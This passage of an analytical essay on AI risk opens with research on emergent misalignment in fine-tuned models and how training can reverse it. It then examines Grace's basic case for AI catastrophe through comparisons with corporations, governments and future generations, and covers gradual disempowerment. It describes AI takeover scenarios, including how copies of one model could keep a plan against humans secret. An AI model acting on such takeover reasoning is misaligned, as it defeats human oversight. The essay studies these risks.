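Developers can sometimes separate the traits. Anthropic reports that changing the training prompts can prevent emergent misalignment. The idea is that if the prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, a model can learn to write it without also learning to be malicious. Wang and colleagues found that further training could also undo the misalignment. Training on just 120 examples of secure code reduced one model's misalignment to 0.1%, and training on 120 correct answers about health reduced it to 0.5%.

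Such repairs may be less reliable than they look. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this effect was due to differences in answer length. After removing those differences, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. They concluded that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work had suggested.

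If bad traits occur together, good ones might too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues investigate whether rewarding good behaviour in realistic situations improves a model's behaviour elsewhere. If it does, well-behaved language models would be easier to build, but this would not show that intelligence brings good values by itself, because developers would still have to choose which behaviour to reward.

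## The basic case for AI catastrophe, applied to corporations and future generations

AI systems with bad goals would cause a catastrophe only if they could also overpower people. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, pieced together the whole argument from many conversations with people who worry about AI ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It has three steps:

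1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one will probably pursue goals.
2. The outcomes these systems want will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe.
3. If most of the systems have such bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

"Superhuman" here means somewhat more capable than the most capable person. The first step relies mainly on systems that pursue goals being useful, though training may also produce them by accident. The second relies on arguments like the one from counting possible goals. Grace adds that a system with a bad goal can be useful for a while. For example, one whose only goal was to maximise a company's revenue might earn a great deal before it had enough influence to harm society. In the third step, the systems either destroy humanity quickly, perhaps after repeatedly improving themselves, or slowly accumulate power because they are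 far more intelligent than people.

Grace then put corporations in place of AI systems. In shortened form, the two arguments compare as follows:

| Step | AI systems | Corporations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They will pursue goals, because that makes them useful. | They pursue goals, because that makes them profitable. |
| 2 | Nobody knows how to give them human values, and slightly different values could be disastrous. | The same premise. |
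| 3 | They will be more capable than any person, so they will take control of the future. | They are more capable than any person, so they will take control of the future. |

Corporations do cause real problems, Grace writes, but "we do not generally consider such issues existentially deadly". She says there may be good reasons why companies haven't destroyed the world, but then the original argument has to include those reasons, so that it applies to AI and not to companies. Two years later, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* restated the case in four steps and still listed corporations as an objection that needs an answer.

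### Are corporations harmless?

Some people accept the conclusion about corporations. In a LessWrong discussion of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, one reader found it obvious that some corporations could threaten humanity's existence if left unchecked. The reader argued that large companies have knowingly done great harm for profit and would do more without penalties. There is some historical support for this view. The East India Company conquered much of India with its own army and ruled there until the British government took over in 1858. Kuipers (2012) thinks there is very little risk of robots taking over the world, but describes corporations as artificial creatures that already live among us and must be made to behave responsibly.

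Another reply to Grace is that governments are a better comparison than companies, because they are the most powerful human organisations. They have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them, and some have brought disaster on huge numbers of people. But no government has ever ruled everyone, and none seems to last forever. The reply gives the example of a second Earth with no organisation larger than a family, whose people ask us whether larger ones would be dangerous. It would be a mistake to tell them only about companies, which may look tame partly because governments don't let them own nuclear weapons.

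Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence than it seems, because only survivors could observe it.

But the conclusion of Grace's parallel is that corporations will *very likely* ruin the future, and hardly anyone believes that. Even the LessWrong reader declined to give a probability when asked. The parallel is therefore a problem for people who think AI catastrophe is very likely, but much less of one for those who say only that AI is dangerous enough to need strict control.

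### What holds corporations back

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answer that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. A company employs only a small fraction of the world's people, and its employees want different things and have trouble coordinating.

Most importantly, corporations are made of people. A plan to poison the oceans for profit would need directors, engineers and ships' crews, who have to live on the same planet and could go to prison even if the company gained.

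People also limit how clever a company can be. In the video *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation?*, Robert Miles simulates a company that asks people for ideas and keeps the best one. The quality of the ideas follows a bell curve with an average score of 100. The best of 100 people's ideas scores about 125 on average, and the best of 1,000 only about 135. Someone at the top also has to recognise the best idea. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but the move more or less won the game. A company of human Go players would almost certainly have rejected it.

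A company cannot react faster than its staff, either. Miles compares it to a disk sent by post, which delivers a lot of data but takes days to arrive. He thinks companies are controllable largely because they are slow enough for even governments to deal with them sometimes. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* uses Bostrom's distinction between superintelligence that comes from speed, from numbers and from better thinking. Corporations come closest to the second kind, while an AI system could have all three.

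Companies also find it hard to keep secrets. A comment on Carlsmith's essay *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* points out that anyone planning violence has to tell other people, and each of them may expose the plan. If each accomplice independently has a 5% chance of exposing it, a plan with 20 accomplices stays secret 36% of the time, and one with 100 less than 1% of the time. The commenter expects AI systems to have the same problem, since they won't necessarily see themselves as one side in a war against humans. But copies of a single model may not decide independently. If they all made the same choice, the plan would stay secret 95% of the time, however many copies there were.

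Finally, companies need human customers and workers, and they can grow only by hiring and training more people. Copying an AI system takes only computing power.

None of these differences appears in the three steps. The reasons behind the third step come closest, because they include self-improvement and "far greater intelligence". Grace applied both to corporations, although a company cannot redesign its employees' brains. She admits that a couple of pieces don't carry over, but doesn't think they are integral. Self-improvement and far greater intelligence do seem integral, because without them little explains how the systems would take control. Her parallel is less well supported here than the original argument.

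However, the original argument has a gap in the same place. It starts with systems *somewhat* more capable than the best human and ends with systems that have *far* greater intelligence. Corporations fit the first description, at least on many tasks, but that hasn't been enough for them to take over the world, so Grace's objection holds against the argument as she states it.

### Adding the missing premise

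Jenner and Treutlein fill the gap by changing the argument. They expect people to keep building more capable systems until some could overpower humanity, and do not claim that a slightly superhuman system could take over. Competition is one reason people would keep building. If one political party uses AI to place its advertisements, the other needs a system that can win an election against that AI, which is a harder task.

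A reader responded with another parallel, about soldiers. For much of history a trained soldier was only slightly more dangerous than a civilian, but weapons kept improving. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a modern force could probably have done it with far fewer. By the same reasoning, a single soldier will eventually be able to conquer the world. The mistake is to assume that only the soldier's weapons improve. Likewise, people who face very advanced AI will have had more practice controlling AI, and may have other AI systems on their side. Grace similarly says that we should compare AI agents with people who have the latest AI tools.

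This parallel works because most soldiers serve someone other than the would-be conqueror. It carries over to AI only if people can rely on some AI systems to restrain the rest. A defender of Jenner and Treutlein's argument replied that AI may improve much faster than people learn to deal with it, and that nobody yet knows how well AI systems will work as checks on one another.

The basic case therefore needs the further premises that AI systems will surpass organised humanity with all its tools, and that they will not keep each other in check. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

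The same defender also described a quieter failure, in which AI systems obey the law and people still own everything on paper, but people find it harder and harder to get what they want. The critic answered that people already live with companies and states that are cleverer than they are. Skilful marketing had sometimes led the critic to buy a bad product, but the critic still thought life was much better in a modern economy than in the Stone Age.

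### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why this arrangement might not last. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of the economy, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies need workers, who spend their wages as customers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even harmful ideologies need living followers, so the most destructive ones tend to die out with the communities that adopt them.

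AI could eventually take over all of these roles without any AI system plotting against anyone. Each company would replace its staff because its competitors were doing so, and each state would automate its army for the same reason. As evidence of what might follow, Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which depend less on their citizens because they live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes.

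Corporations, unlike AI, depend on people, which helps explain why they have not destroyed us, but AI may end that dependence. Kulveit and colleagues in effect accept a version of Grace's parallel conclusion, that companies and states could become an existential threat once they no longer need human workers, customers or soldiers.

They do not expect institutions to correct one another reliably. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves the immediate problem of poverty, but people then depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies can also influence the governments that are supposed to restrain them, as the tobacco industry did for decades. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

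*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the process could begin before AI systems work alone. People will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work does not reflect their human members' values, important work will already have begun to drift from what people want.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) answers the worry about disempowerment by saying that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that elections might continue, but they think governments would have less reason to respond to voters and could suppress protests more easily.

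Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have often resisted or redirected new technologies. They also act on what they expect, as when a rumour that a bank will fail causes a run on it. The prospect of powerful AI could therefore set off a major social conflict before the AI arrives. This is a good objection to treating the slide as inevitable, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, including taxes on AI revenue and laws requiring human oversight. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that give up the benefits of AI may fall behind those that don't. Neither side has measured how strong the resistance would be.

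The argument would prove too much if it said that people always lose their influence when nobody needs their work. Retired people do little paid work and do not serve in armies, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them. But they have allies among workers, who include their own children and who hope to retire themselves. If AI did nearly all the work, the people who depended on the state would have no such allies among those who kept it running. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that disempowerment could happen this way, and their case is plausible.

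### Hanson on our descendants

Robin Hanson, the economist who defended the hard-steps model, compares AI systems with future humans. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* he makes three assumptions:

- Human cultures can differ enormously from one another.
- Over the last 100,000 years, they have changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy.
- That pace will become more than 50 times as fast in the next century or so.

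If culture changed 50 times faster than it does now, 20 years would bring as much change as a thousand years do today. People could then live to see, and come into conflict with, humans who have very different values and much more power. If different values and greater power are enough reason to fear AI, the same reasoning applies to our descendants.

Hanson names three ways a sudden takeover by a single AI would differ from this. The AI would be made of "metal and math" instead of flesh, the change would come much faster, and a lone AI would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubts that the first difference matters much and finds the second implausible. One of his readers noticed that the list does not highlight that all humans die in the AI scenario.

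Hanson's parallel applies differently to the fear of being killed and the fear that the future will contain nothing we value. Every generation has grown old among younger people with somewhat different values and better technology, and the young have mostly let the old live in peace. So different values and greater power alone don't make murder likely. But the old brought up the young, who often love them and expect to grow old too, and AI systems might have no such reasons to spare us.

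Hanson thinks AI systems will have other reasons to spare us. He expects developers to design them to fill human roles, so they will think and act roughly as people do, and laws will restrain them as laws restrain us. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument, because a system can do a human job without having human values, and laws that protect people may not hold if AI systems have most of the hard power. Hanson asks people who trust our descendants how sure they are that those descendants would spare earlier generations in a world that changed so quickly.

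In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz retells an exchange between Grace and Hanson about the value of the future. Grace suggested that people have core values, such as experiencing happiness, that have changed much less than the rest, and that human biology may limit how far our values can drift. Hanson replied that the ancients cared less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows how varied human values can be. Grace's position seems stronger, because great variety among human cultures does not show that human values could become *anything*, and a culture that cared only about paperclips would be unlike any on record.

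Carlsmith asks what would follow if Hanson were right that our descendants' values would seem worthless to us, even after we had fully understood and reflected on them. That would give anyone who cares about the future a reason to influence those values, but it would not be a reason to stop worrying about AI.

People who dislike this conclusion often say that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't control our values. Carlsmith answers that almost everyone is glad to have the values they were given. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that we had not interfered with theirs. He thinks it makes more sense to ask whether the *Greeks* would be glad on reflection. If we could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning explains much of the change in values, so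 he cannot reassure us that we would approve of our descendants' values on reflection.

Accepting the parallel conclusion is therefore not absurd. Parents and schools already try to influence the next generation's values. Fixing today's values forever would be much worse, because it would also prevent moral progress. Carlsmith says that caring about the future doesn't require fixing them. He is still somewhat uncomfortable with the idea of controlling what future people value, and thinks people who want to align AI should be too.

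In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay in Quillette, Hanson argues that we must free our artificial descendants to choose what they will become. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes the fear of AI partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change. This may explain why some people are afraid, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Hanson has also warned that drift in human culture could do catastrophic harm, so he does not regard our descendants' values as harmless.

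His parallel narrows the case for fearing AI. Different values and greater power are not enough to single out AI, so people who fear it more than their own descendants need evidence that AI systems would differ from us more than those descendants would, or would be more willing to kill us.
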